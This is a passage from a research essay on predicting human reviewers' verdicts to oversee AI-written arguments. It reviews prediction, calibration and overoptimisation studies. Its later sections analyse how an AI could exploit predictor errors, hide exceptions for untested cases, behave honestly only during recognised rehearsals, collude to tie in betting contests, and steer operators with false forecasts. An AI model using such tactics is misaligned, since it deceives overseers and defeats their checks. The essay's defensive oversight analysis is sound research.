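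Rahman and colleagues see this as promising for AI supervision, and a more accurate judge may well be a better supervisor. But a model that is right more often than the person it imitates must mispredict some of that person's answers. Suppose a reviewer judges ten claims and gets seven right. A perfect predictor of that reviewer makes the same three mistakes, so a judge that gets all ten right matches the reviewer on only seven. Equal accuracy doesn't imply good prediction either, because a judge that gets seven right but makes its three mistakes on other claims matches the reviewer on only four.

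The models judged the same debates that people had judged. GPT-4o's verdict matched the person's 66.1% of the time with profiles and 67.9% without them. The profiles made the model more accurate, but no better at predicting the verdicts of the people they described.

Two simple rules would have done better than either version. Always predicting the correct answer would have matched participants' answers 70.1% of the time, because that is how often they were right. Predicting that participants would keep the answer they gave before each debate would have been right about 74% of the time, because they changed it in only about 26% of cases.

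| Prediction of the person's verdict after the debate | How often it matches |
|---|---|
| The person's own answer before the debate | about 74% |
| The correct answer | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a profile | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with the person's profile | 66.1% |
| Random guess | 50% |

The comparison puts GPT-4o at some disadvantage, because it was given neither the correct answers nor people's first answers. But the comparison still shows that 68% agreement is weak evidence that software can model people, since software could reach a similar figure by being good at the subject.

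To separate the two, researchers can calculate how often the verdicts would match if the model's mistakes had nothing to do with the person's. If the person is right with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*, this is *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*), the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, then gives the share of the remaining distance that the model covers:

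kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 would mean that the model made exactly the person's mistakes, and 0 that their mistakes were unrelated. For GPT-4o without profiles, expected agreement is 58.0%, so kappa is about 0.24. With profiles, expected agreement rises to 61.5% and kappa falls to about 0.12. These figures are rough because the 78.5% accuracy comes from debates in which the debaters also knew the judge's profile, while the agreement figures come from the debates that people saw. Using 77.3%, the accuracy when the debaters did not know the profile, hardly changes the result.

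To judge how high kappa could go, researchers would need to know how consistently people judge the same debates a second time. They should also report agreement separately for the claims that people got wrong, because an overseer most needs to foresee reviewers' mistakes.

In one setting, where a single AI argued for one side, profiles did raise GPT-4o's agreement with people, from 52.2% to 64.7%. This may be because people rely more on their prior beliefs when they hear only one side, which makes those beliefs more useful for prediction. If so, the same may apply to nodes, which have no opponent to point out flaws.

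Other debate studies don't measure agreement with people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared AI judges' verdicts on programming problems and visual puzzles with the correct answers. Adding an AI critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the judges tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Human reviewers may do this more or less often than models, in which case a model's own verdict would be a poor guide to theirs.

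*Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) reviews 83 papers on judging the quality of arguments. The main obstacles it identifies are that researchers mean many different things by quality and that people perceive it differently. It cites two studies in which characteristics of the audience, such as personality or ideology, often affected an argument's persuasiveness more than its language did. Barstad's nodes avoid part of this problem because reviewers judge only whether a conclusion follows from listed assumptions. That judgment should depend less on the reader's ideology than a judgment of whether an essay is convincing, provided that the reviewer can keep the two questions apart.

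### Votes on the US Supreme Court

Supreme Court justices are experts who study long written arguments, and they leave an unusually good record of their verdicts. Each justice usually votes to uphold or reverse a lower court's decision, and a justice who has served since 2010 has voted in roughly a thousand cases.

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned an open language model on the Court's cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The model used information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. Stiglitz tested it on the next term, which had 501 votes in fewer than 60 cases. Testing on a later term is stricter than mixing all the years together, because the training data contain no information about how the justices were leaning in the test year.

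| Forecaster | Votes predicted correctly | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| People on a forecasting website, combined | 81% | 76% |
| Always predict "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The model beat the human forecasters on cases but not on votes. There were so few cases that the difference between 82% and 76% amounts to three or four of them. The model was 9 percentage points more accurate than always predicting "reverse" on both cases and votes, so combining the justices' predicted votes did not increase its advantage. The human forecasters could use news commentary and wait until just before the decision, while the model's predictions were final when oral argument ended.

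Stiglitz also measured calibration, apparently for the first time in this field. The expected calibration error was about 6 percentage points and the Brier score was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this score with the 0.35 that a forecaster would get by predicting reversal with certainty for every vote, but that baseline is easy to beat. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score about 0.23. The model's error is about a quarter lower than that, a reduction similar to that of the best predictions of survey answers by Park and colleagues.

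The easiest cases to predict were those that the Court decided in June, which are often its most controversial, and the model got 90% of them right. Stiglitz suggests that this is because they divide the justices along familiar lines, such as ideology. Oral argument also improved the predictions considerably, especially for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor. A justice's questions are early reactions to the case being predicted, much like the participants' first answers in the debate study. No such reactions would exist for a node that no person has seen, so the overall result is weaker evidence about predicting reviewers who never begin a review than about predicting those who have already started.

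In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four leading language models on every case argued in the following term. They found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that conventional measures overstated their performance.

### Whether maintainers accept code

Open-source projects provide millions of verdicts on code. A contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge it or close it. These decisions could be used to train a predictor, but a maintainer who merges a change is approving of more than its correctness.

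METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows the difference between passing automated tests and getting a reviewer's approval. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The changes were attempts to fix real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that checks solutions automatically. After adjusting for inconsistency in the reviews, METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the issue. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably do better, but passing the tests would still be an imperfect predictor of approval.

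Failing the tests predicted rejection much better than passing them predicted approval. Maintainers also reviewed a few failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix among them for only one issue. Software could therefore predict rejection with some confidence when tests fail, but would need other evidence to predict approval.

METR also resubmitted 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only about 68% of them, so a predictor that repeated the original decisions would have been wrong about a third of the time. The experiment may explain part of the discrepancy, since the maintainers lacked the usual automated checks and were looking at old issues. They still rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from reviewers setting different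 thresholds for approval. If so, asking them how serious the problems are would give a predictor more to learn from than asking for a yes or no.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, trained several models to predict whether projects would merge a change, using only information available when the contributor submitted it. They conclude that prediction is feasible because the best models have F1 scores above 0.95. The F1 score combines the share of predicted merges that were correct with the share of actual merges that the model found. But always predicting a merge does almost exactly as well:

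| Method | Accuracy | F1 score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 92.0% | 0.958 | 0.676 |
| Always predict "merged" | 91.8% | 0.957 | 0.500 |

The last column, AUC, is more informative. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen merged change above a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.676, the model has some ability to tell them apart, but it would score the rejected change higher about a third of the time. Argument networks would have the same problem if, as expected, reviewers accepted nearly every node.

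The model's most useful inputs included the lengths of the description and the title, and it did not analyse what the code does. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) reports a slightly higher AUC, about 0.72, using features of the request given to an AI. Neither result shows how well software could predict verdicts by reading the code itself, which would be the relevant test for nodes.

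Some studies report far higher figures. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.960 for changes by AI agents and 0.878 for changes by people. Before relying on such a figure, a developer should check when each piece of information the model uses became available. Pansuriya and colleagues cite an earlier model by Dey and Mockus whose AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.77 without the properties of a pull request that change after submission. A long discussion, for instance, may mean that reviewers have found a problem. A model that uses such information gets its prediction partly from the review itself, so it can't help a developer who wants to avoid the review.

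Who wrote a change also affects its chance of being merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that, after adjusting for the project and the period, projects merge 84.3% of changes by Claude but 43% of those by another agent, Devin. A predictor trained mostly on one agent's work could be badly overconfident about another's.

Maintainers sometimes reject code for reasons unrelated to whether it works. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Some maintainers gave technical reasons, such as an incorrect fix or code that would not build. Others cited a breach of the project's AI policy, objected to AI contributions on principle, or said only that the change looked AI-generated. Most closed the change without comment or review. Software trained on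 these outcomes could learn to predict them well, but a low predicted chance of approval would be weak evidence about whether the program is safe to run.

A maintainer may also merge a change that contains a bug, so developers who want verdicts on correctness would have to ask about it separately. METR did something close to this when it asked maintainers whether their main objection was to the code's functionality, its effect on other code, or its quality. A score function could then give a predicted objection to functionality much more weight than one to style.

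### Where programmers misread code

Research on confusing code comes closer to studying small, isolated steps. Gopstein and colleagues looked for "atoms of confusion", the smallest patterns that reliably make programmers misunderstand code. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) explains that they collected candidates from sources such as a contest for deliberately obscure programs, then had programmers work out by hand what short snippets do. Programmers counted as confused when their reading differed from what the code does. Each snippet therefore had a correct answer, as most nodes about code would.

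*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) gives the example `V1 && F2();`. In many programming languages, this line runs the function `F2` only if `V1` is true, although the word "if" doesn't appear. Suppose a node claims that `F2` runs every time the program reaches this line. The claim is false, but some reviewers may misread the code and accept it. A good predictor would estimate how many reviewers will do so, rather than forecast that everyone will reject the node because the claim is false.

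*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) measured a language model's perplexity, which is high when the next piece of text is hard for the model to predict. Perplexity differed between confusing snippets of code and clearer versions of them, and it tended to peak at the confusing patterns. The peaks also corresponded to electrical activity in the brains of people reading the code. A developer could therefore use perplexity to flag lines that reviewers might misread, without collecting new verdicts.

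This evidence is a limited basis for predicting verdicts. Perplexity may show where people hesitate, but not how likely they are to reach a wrong conclusion or what that conclusion will be. Some perplexity peaks also fall outside the known confusing patterns, perhaps because those parts of the code confuse only the model. People also use cues that may matter less to models. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* cites a study of ten language models which concluded that the models do not benefit from indentation and line breaks in the way people do. Misleading indentation could therefore deceive a reviewer without causing a peak in the model's perplexity.

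### Small steps judged alone

None of these studies compares predicted and real verdicts of the kind Barstad needs, in which a particular reviewer sees one step of an argument and says whether its conclusion follows. The debates, court cases and pull requests are much larger than a single step. The experiments on confusing code use pieces of about the right size, but the comparisons with language models concern signs of confusion rather than individual verdicts. Collections of human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions could be a starting point, although a labeller who has read the earlier steps is answering a different question from a reviewer who sees only one.

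There is reason to expect better results on nodes, because much of the existing material is difficult or divisive by design. The Supreme Court mostly takes cases on which good arguments conflict, and Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose controversial claims. An AI writing an argument network would instead search for steps whose verdicts are easy to predict. The predictor would then need to be reliable in the cases where it is most confident, and average accuracy is a poor measure of that.

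The existing tests are too small to settle this. Even if Stiglitz's model had predicted all 501 votes correctly, and the votes were independent, the result would only rule out error rates above about 0.6%, while a network of 1,000 nodes would need an error rate of 0.01%. A calibration error of 6 percentage points, which is respectable for court votes, is also too large to distinguish 99% from 99.99%.

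A first experiment could still show whether the approach has promise. Developers could cut human-written proofs and programs into 300 nodes, plant subtle errors in some, and have ten reviewers judge each node on its own. At 15 minutes per verdict, this would take 750 hours of reviewers' time. Developers would record the predictor's probabilities for every reviewer beforehand and compare its log loss with that of three simpler methods. The first gives every node the average acceptance rate. The second uses the same AI's judgment of whether the node is valid and assumes that reviewers will agree. The third uses the verdicts of the other nine reviewers. Beating the second method on nodes that reviewers misjudge would show that the software predicts people's mistakes and does not merely check the argument, while beating the third would show that it captures something about the individual reviewer.

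## Testing predictions about material that people are not shown

The experiment just described would use arguments written by people, but operators would mainly need predictions about arguments written by an AI. Checking a prediction means showing the node to a reviewer, and Barstad expects that operators may be unwilling to do this for large parts of the range the predictor must cover.

He suggests several ways to shrink the untested part. Operators would start with human-written arguments and allow exceptions gradually. They would first show people only AI-written nodes that look harmless, such as pure mathematics without pictures, and any of several filters could veto a node. Reviewers would work for a limited period without internet access or much contact with the people running the AI, so a manipulated reviewer could do little damage.

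People would still not be shown some nodes, and a predictor that does well on other nodes may do badly on these. The simpler reason is distribution shift. An AI that searches millions of phrasings for the highest score may produce nodes unlike anything a person would write, and the predictor may predict people's judgments of those poorly.

The predictor may also treat unchecked cases differently. Suppose one program predicts honestly everywhere, while another predicts honestly only for nodes that look human-written and gives all others a 99.99% chance of acceptance. If operators test only human-written nodes, both programs get the same score, and the operators can't tell which one is honest. More varied test material should help with distribution shift, but a predictor can still exploit unchecked cases if it can recognise them, and more capable predictors will probably be better at recognising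 them.

### How well calibration carries over

A predictor's calibration can fail on new material before its accuracy does. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites one study in which calibration got worse on new kinds of data even where accuracy partly held up. It also cites a study in which larger models tended to do better on both measures.

Much of the evidence concerns whether a model's confidence in its own answers matches how often they are correct, which is a different task from predicting people's judgments. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adjusted a model's confidence using one set of questions, then tested the adjustment on another. The table shows the error on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, where lower is better.

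| Questions used to fit the adjustment | Simple adjustment | Adjustment using features of the model's written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Other MMLU questions | 0.137 | 0.113 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.195 | 0.128 |
| PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure subjects) | 0.439 | 0.240 |
| None (no adjustment) | 0.233 | 0.233 |

The simple adjustment fitted on PopQA nearly doubled the error. Features of the reasoning transferred better, perhaps because they mean roughly the same thing in every subject. If nodes behave similarly, calibrating by the form of a step, such as an induction, might work better for developers than calibrating by its topic.

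Two other studies are more encouraging. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to be calibrated on mathematics problems, and they were also better calibrated than the alternatives on two other sets of questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimated confidence from agreement between a model's answers. The method's formal guarantee does not hold when the data change, but its calibration error on new languages was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. However, one variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities on new kinds of mathematics problem, and developers could not have detected this failure from its results on familiar data.

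How well language models predict people's answers also varies between surveys. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on an American survey and on a survey of values in 63 countries. On the American survey, the models at best matched a baseline, which was a lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the international survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline and gave lower probabilities to people's real answers. As in the comparison by Ahn and colleagues, the baseline could use other people's answers to the same questions.

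Like the digital twins discussed earlier, the models also relied too heavily on weak clues. In one American example, people's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. More capable models were no better in this respect. A predictor of verdicts might similarly give too much weight to the fact that a reviewer is a logician.

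Results also vary by topic. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models some of a Taiwanese voter's survey answers and had them predict the others. The best model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common answer. Average accuracy ranged from 67% on which party would best improve welfare to 23% on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification. The independence question had an 11-point scale, which makes exact predictions harder, but a conventional statistical model trained on other voters' answers still got 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the language models hedge on this sensitive subject. If so, predictions may be least reliable on sensitive topics, which operators are especially reluctant to show people.

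Developers can correct some of these errors without human answers to the new question. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) used people's answers to other questions to adjust the predictions of digital twins. Its best method improved the predictions in every setting tested, across three datasets and three language models. The adjustment depends on the old and new questions sharing a structure that carries over, which developers can't confirm without answers to the new ones. Wang and colleagues applied a correction learned from one group of Americans to another group who had never answered the questions. Without those answers, they could study how stable the corrected estimates were, but not whether they were accurate.

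### Betting contests

Barstad's main remedy is the Bayes-game, in which two AI systems bet on the results of experiments. In the simplest version, each system receives a node and some facts about a reviewer, then bets on the reviewer's verdict. The game is zero-sum, and confident bets win more when they are right but lose far more when they are wrong. Each system can also bet against any of its opponent's predictions that it rates as overconfident.

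Barstad doesn't give a formula, but the difference between the two systems' log losses would work. Suppose system A gives a node a 99% chance of acceptance and system B gives it 90%. If the reviewer accepts the node, A wins about 0.10 points from B. If the reviewer objects, A loses about 2.30 points. A gains on average only if reviewers accept more than about 96% of such nodes.

A contest also helps operators decide what to check. If 10 of 10,000 predictions are badly wrong and operators check 100 at random, they have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. An opponent that can narrow the suspect predictions down to 100 makes the search much easier.

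But nobody can settle a bet about a node that no one reviews. Barstad concedes that the systems might guess, perhaps with high confidence, which experiments operators will never run, and would then gain nothing by being accurate about them. The contest also fails to expose a mistake that both systems make, because neither will bet against it. Barstad reports no trials of Bayes-games, so the case for them is still theoretical.

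### Making hidden exceptions costly

In another version of the game, the systems submit programs that make predictions for a whole class of experiments. Barstad would reward short programs, because a hidden exception usually takes extra code. In his example, a program must calculate the area of a square, and the tests cover only squares with sides between 3.2 and 4.77. One system wants people to believe that a square with sides of 10 has an area of 43. It could submit `43 if side == 10 else side * side` instead of the honest program, `side * side`. Both programs pass every test, but the dishonest one is longer, so the system that submits it loses points to a competitor that submits the honest one.

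Operators could also measure how general a program is by removing or simplifying parts of it and counting how many outputs change. A part that affects the output for very few inputs might be a hidden exception.

Both tests can also penalise correct programs. Suppose a program must calculate the absolute value of a number but is checked only on positive numbers. Both `x` and `abs(x)` pass every check, and `x` is shorter, but it is wrong for every negative number. Likewise, if reviewers respond differently to AI-written nodes, the shortest program that fits their verdicts on human-written nodes will miss the difference. The generality test might flag a rule that predicts rare objections from careful reviewers, even though such a rule is among the most valuable a predictor could contain.

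Most current predictors are neural networks with billions of weights, and a short program that runs such a network could still contain an exception somewhere in the weights. So developers would need a measure of complexity that includes the network. Competition on length also works only if the competitor leaves the exception out. Two systems that both act to mislead the operators in the same way could include it and tie.

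Barstad suggests a way to detect predictions that fit only the testable cases. Operators would tell the systems which experiments they might run, and would sometimes make that range narrower than necessary. If predictions about geometry change when geometry is removed from the range, the systems were probably fitting their predictions to the tests. Operators would also sometimes claim that the range is wider than it is.

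Even a small chance of a check can deter false predictions. If a false prediction gains the predictor 1 point but loses it 100 points when operators check it, lying raises its expected score only if the chance of a check is below 1%. If operators only pretend that they might check, the chance is zero, and the threat does not deter a system that detects the bluff. Operators could make the threat real by showing isolated reviewers a few randomly chosen nodes from the off-limits categories, but they would have to accept the risk that made those nodes off limits.

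### Linked predictions

A false prediction is harder to maintain if it has to fit with many others, because each link between them gives the opponent another chance to prove the system wrong. Barstad divides the data from an experiment into its specification, the observations made while it runs, and its result. In his example, systems that predict where a simulated ball will end up must also predict its position in the first frame of a video, derive later frames from earlier ones, and derive the result from the last frame.

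Observations of a review might include eye tracking, keystrokes or a brain scan. Suppose a system predicts that a reviewer will overlook a division by zero. It might also have to predict how long the reviewer spends on that line and whether they look back at the assumption that *x* equals *y*. Its opponent could cross-examine it, and the system would lose many points for any contradiction.

Survey evidence suggests that linked predictions expose errors that single ones miss. Suppose the same half of reviewers accepts nodes X and Y, because both require an understanding of induction. A predictor that treats the verdicts as independent can get both averages right, but it will predict that 25% of reviewers accept both nodes when the true figure is 50%.

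*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) found errors of this kind in simulations of two surveys by checking whether the simulated respondents' sets of answers covered those of real people. In the main tests, every language model did worse than a baseline that drew the answer to each question independently, and the usual question-by-question measures did not detect this failure. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) reduced the problem by training one model to estimate how common each answer is and another to estimate which answers occur together. Its simulated respondents still matched real people less well than a new sample of real people would.

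Links between predictions are useful only if they are strong. If eye movements are only weakly related to the verdict, a system could predict every eye movement correctly and still forecast the wrong verdict without contradicting itself. Nobody can observe a reviewer reading an off-limits node, so the links help there only if the systems commit to rules that apply to both tested and untested material.

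### Rehearsals

Operators can rehearse the procedure in a field where they can check every answer. They treat part of the field as off limits, run the contest on the rest, then compare the predictions for the withheld part with the real answers. Barstad mentions simulated physics, with the simulator's source code hidden from the AI systems, and plainly harmless physical experiments. To rehearse predicting verdicts, operators could test a predictor on human-written algebra, withhold all verdicts on human-written geometry, and reveal them at the end.

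Survey researchers already use a similar method. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) is a preregistered prospective test, in which researchers commit to their plan before they see the human results, so they cannot adjust the method to fit those results.

The tests are meant to show whether a predictor works in new fields, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many fields the operators withhold. If a predictor passes tests in ten withheld fields, it could still fail in as many as 26% of similar fields, at the 95% confidence level. Collecting a thousand more verdicts in each field would not change that figure.

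Rehearsal material is also safer than the real material. Operators withhold human-written geometry only for the test, but they withhold some AI-written nodes because those nodes might manipulate people. A capable system might recognise a rehearsal and predict honestly until it is over. Passing a rehearsal is therefore better evidence that the system can handle distribution shift than that it won't deliberately deceive, though failing one is still a clear warning.

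### When several predictors agree

Barstad's rule is to trust a prediction only when differently built systems agree on it. This requires no human answers for the off-limits node. The table shows how much shared mistakes weaken the rule when three predictors each mispredict a yes-or-no verdict 5% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Four-fifths of each predictor's errors shared by all three |
|---|---|---|
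| Cases where all three agree | 86% | 97% |
| Cases where all three are wrong | about 0.01% | about 4% |
| Error rate when all three agree | about 0.015% | about 4.1% |

If errors are independent, the rule cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.015% and discards 14% of the cases. If most errors are shared, it cuts the rate only to 4.1%, and the predictors agree more often, which could make operators more confident.

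Recent tests of language models as judges are closer to the second case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A reviewer answers a similar question about a node. Kohli compared the models' verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people, though the models gave their own verdicts rather than predicting people's.

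All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they matched the majority 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine unanimous, independent judges of similar accuracy. Many of the items divide people, so the models' agreement might be more reliable on clearer nodes.

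Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the formula is:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

Better models may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of AI responses with known preferred answers. Ten judges built from smaller models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, while three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4. The three leading models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges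 would.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, but the 21 configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that majority votes among small models added only 0.06% to accuracy once it was near 89%.

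When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so if operators required all the models to agree, the smaller ones would often block correct predictions.

Operators also need to know how many errors the predictors share on the off-limits material. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, but nodes that nobody has reviewed have no trusted verdicts. Correlations measured without care can also mislead. In one of their simulations, when a group of judges with the same bias failed together, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The judges looked more independent even though their majority decisions had become less reliable. Disagreement between predictors is therefore a good reason to abstain,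 but agreement is only weak evidence that a prediction is right.

### Predictions that change the result

A forecast can influence the judgment it predicts. Suppose reviewers see the forecast and defer to it so much that 95% accept a node when the forecast is 95%, and 5% accept it when the forecast is 5%. Either forecast would be perfectly calibrated without containing any information about the node. Operators can avoid this by hiding forecasts from reviewers.

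Stopping forecasts from influencing which experiments operators run is harder. Suppose operators have two explanations of a step and will show reviewers whichever has the higher predicted chance of acceptance. Reviewers would accept explanation A 60% of the time and explanation B 2% of the time. If the predictor forecasts these probabilities accurately, operators choose A, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.67 because the verdict is hard to predict. If it instead forecasts 1% for A and 2% for B, operators choose B, its expected loss falls to 0.10, and the false forecast about A goes undetected because reviewers never see A.

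A proposed remedy is to train two predictors in a zero-sum game, scoring each by how much better it does than its rival on the option that operators choose. A predictor then gains nothing by steering operators toward B, because B is equally easy for both. If one predictor gives A a 1% chance and its honest rival gives it 60%, operators who act on the higher forecast will try A. The dishonest predictor then scores about 2.1 points lower than its rival on average. In the ideal version of this game, both predictors do best by giving honest forecasts.

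The remedy can fail if one predictor is consistently better at certain questions, because that predictor gains by steering operators toward those questions. Using two copies of the same model removes that advantage, but the copies will tend to make the same mistakes. Training is also difficult. Standard methods improve a model through small adjustments, and a small change in a forecast rarely changes which option operators choose. The predictors would therefore get better at forecasting only the options operators already choose. To prevent this, operators would have to try every option at least occasionally, which they can't do when some options are off limits.

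## Keeping the predictor reliable when an AI searches for its errors

Even a predictor that passes every test on ordinary material faces a harder test in use, because the nodes will come from an AI whose training rewards high predicted approval. That AI gains as much from a step the predictor overrates as from a step that reviewers would really approve. If it has to argue for a false claim, overrated steps may be all it can find. The danger here is a false forecast of approval, where reviewers would reject the step if they saw it. (Steps that really do mislead reviewers are a separate problem.)

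Suppose the AI needs one unsound step to complete its argument, and can write many versions of it. Reviewers would reject them all, but the predictor wrongly forecasts approval for 1% of them. If the AI writes 500 versions and the predictor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% lowers this chance to 4.9%, but it returns to 99.3% if the AI writes 50,000 versions. Real versions of a step resemble each other, so the AI would probably need more of them, or more varied ones, to have the same chance.

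The same predictor could do very well in an ordinary test. Suppose the test uses 100,000 nodes from honest arguments, of which reviewers would accept 99,000 and reject 1,000. If the predictor forecasts approval for all the accepted nodes and 10 of the rejected ones, its forecasts of approval are right 99.99% of the time. But if the AI submits only versions that reviewers would reject, every forecast of approval is wrong. The predictor is calibrated for a particular collection of cases, and the AI's search changes which cases it receives.

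*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point about human judges in debates. A judge who is wrong about a tiny share of the questions people normally receive could be wrong about most of the questions that debaters ask once they have trained to play well. Developers can at least run the trained debaters and record the questions they ask.

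### How the curve bends

Developers first encountered this problem with reward models. As a language model trains to raise the reward model's score, its answers improve for a while and then get worse, though the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Gao and colleagues needed too many measurements to pay for human ratings, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy in two ways and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score,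 while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers.

The gain in gold score, *R*, followed a different curve for each method:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The coefficient *α* sets the early gain, and *β* sets how quickly further optimisation reverses it. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the curve can also be written in terms of *n*, the number of candidates. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The table uses invented coefficients, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

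| Candidates per answer | Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, the best choice is about 150 candidates. An operator who sees only the proxy score can't tell when they have passed that point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000, so the shape of the curve was a real prediction.

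Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Overoptimisation was no worse when the language model being optimised had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring if we expect overseen systems to outgrow their overseers, but it rests on only two model sizes.

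Gao and colleagues attribute these curves to two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with a quarter of the gold score's variance, about 80% of any apparent gain is real and the rest is luck. Under this model more optimisation never hurts, so noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. They attribute the fall mainly to the second kind, errors on answers outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

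A third possibility is that the optimised system deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. A predictor used to oversee a very capable AI would be in this situation, so the 2022 curves may understate the problem. The curves also don't account for any difference between the human labels and what people want.

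*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the curve found for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, and correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. There is still no rule for how much human data a given amount of optimisation requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for it.

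Even a small search can find a judge's errors. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, choosing the best of only 10 attempts was enough to exploit the judge in some cases. Letting a model judge itself does not help either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that training a model against its own verdicts, with no correct answer to compare with, made its answers more convincing but not more correct.

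### Training with an opponent

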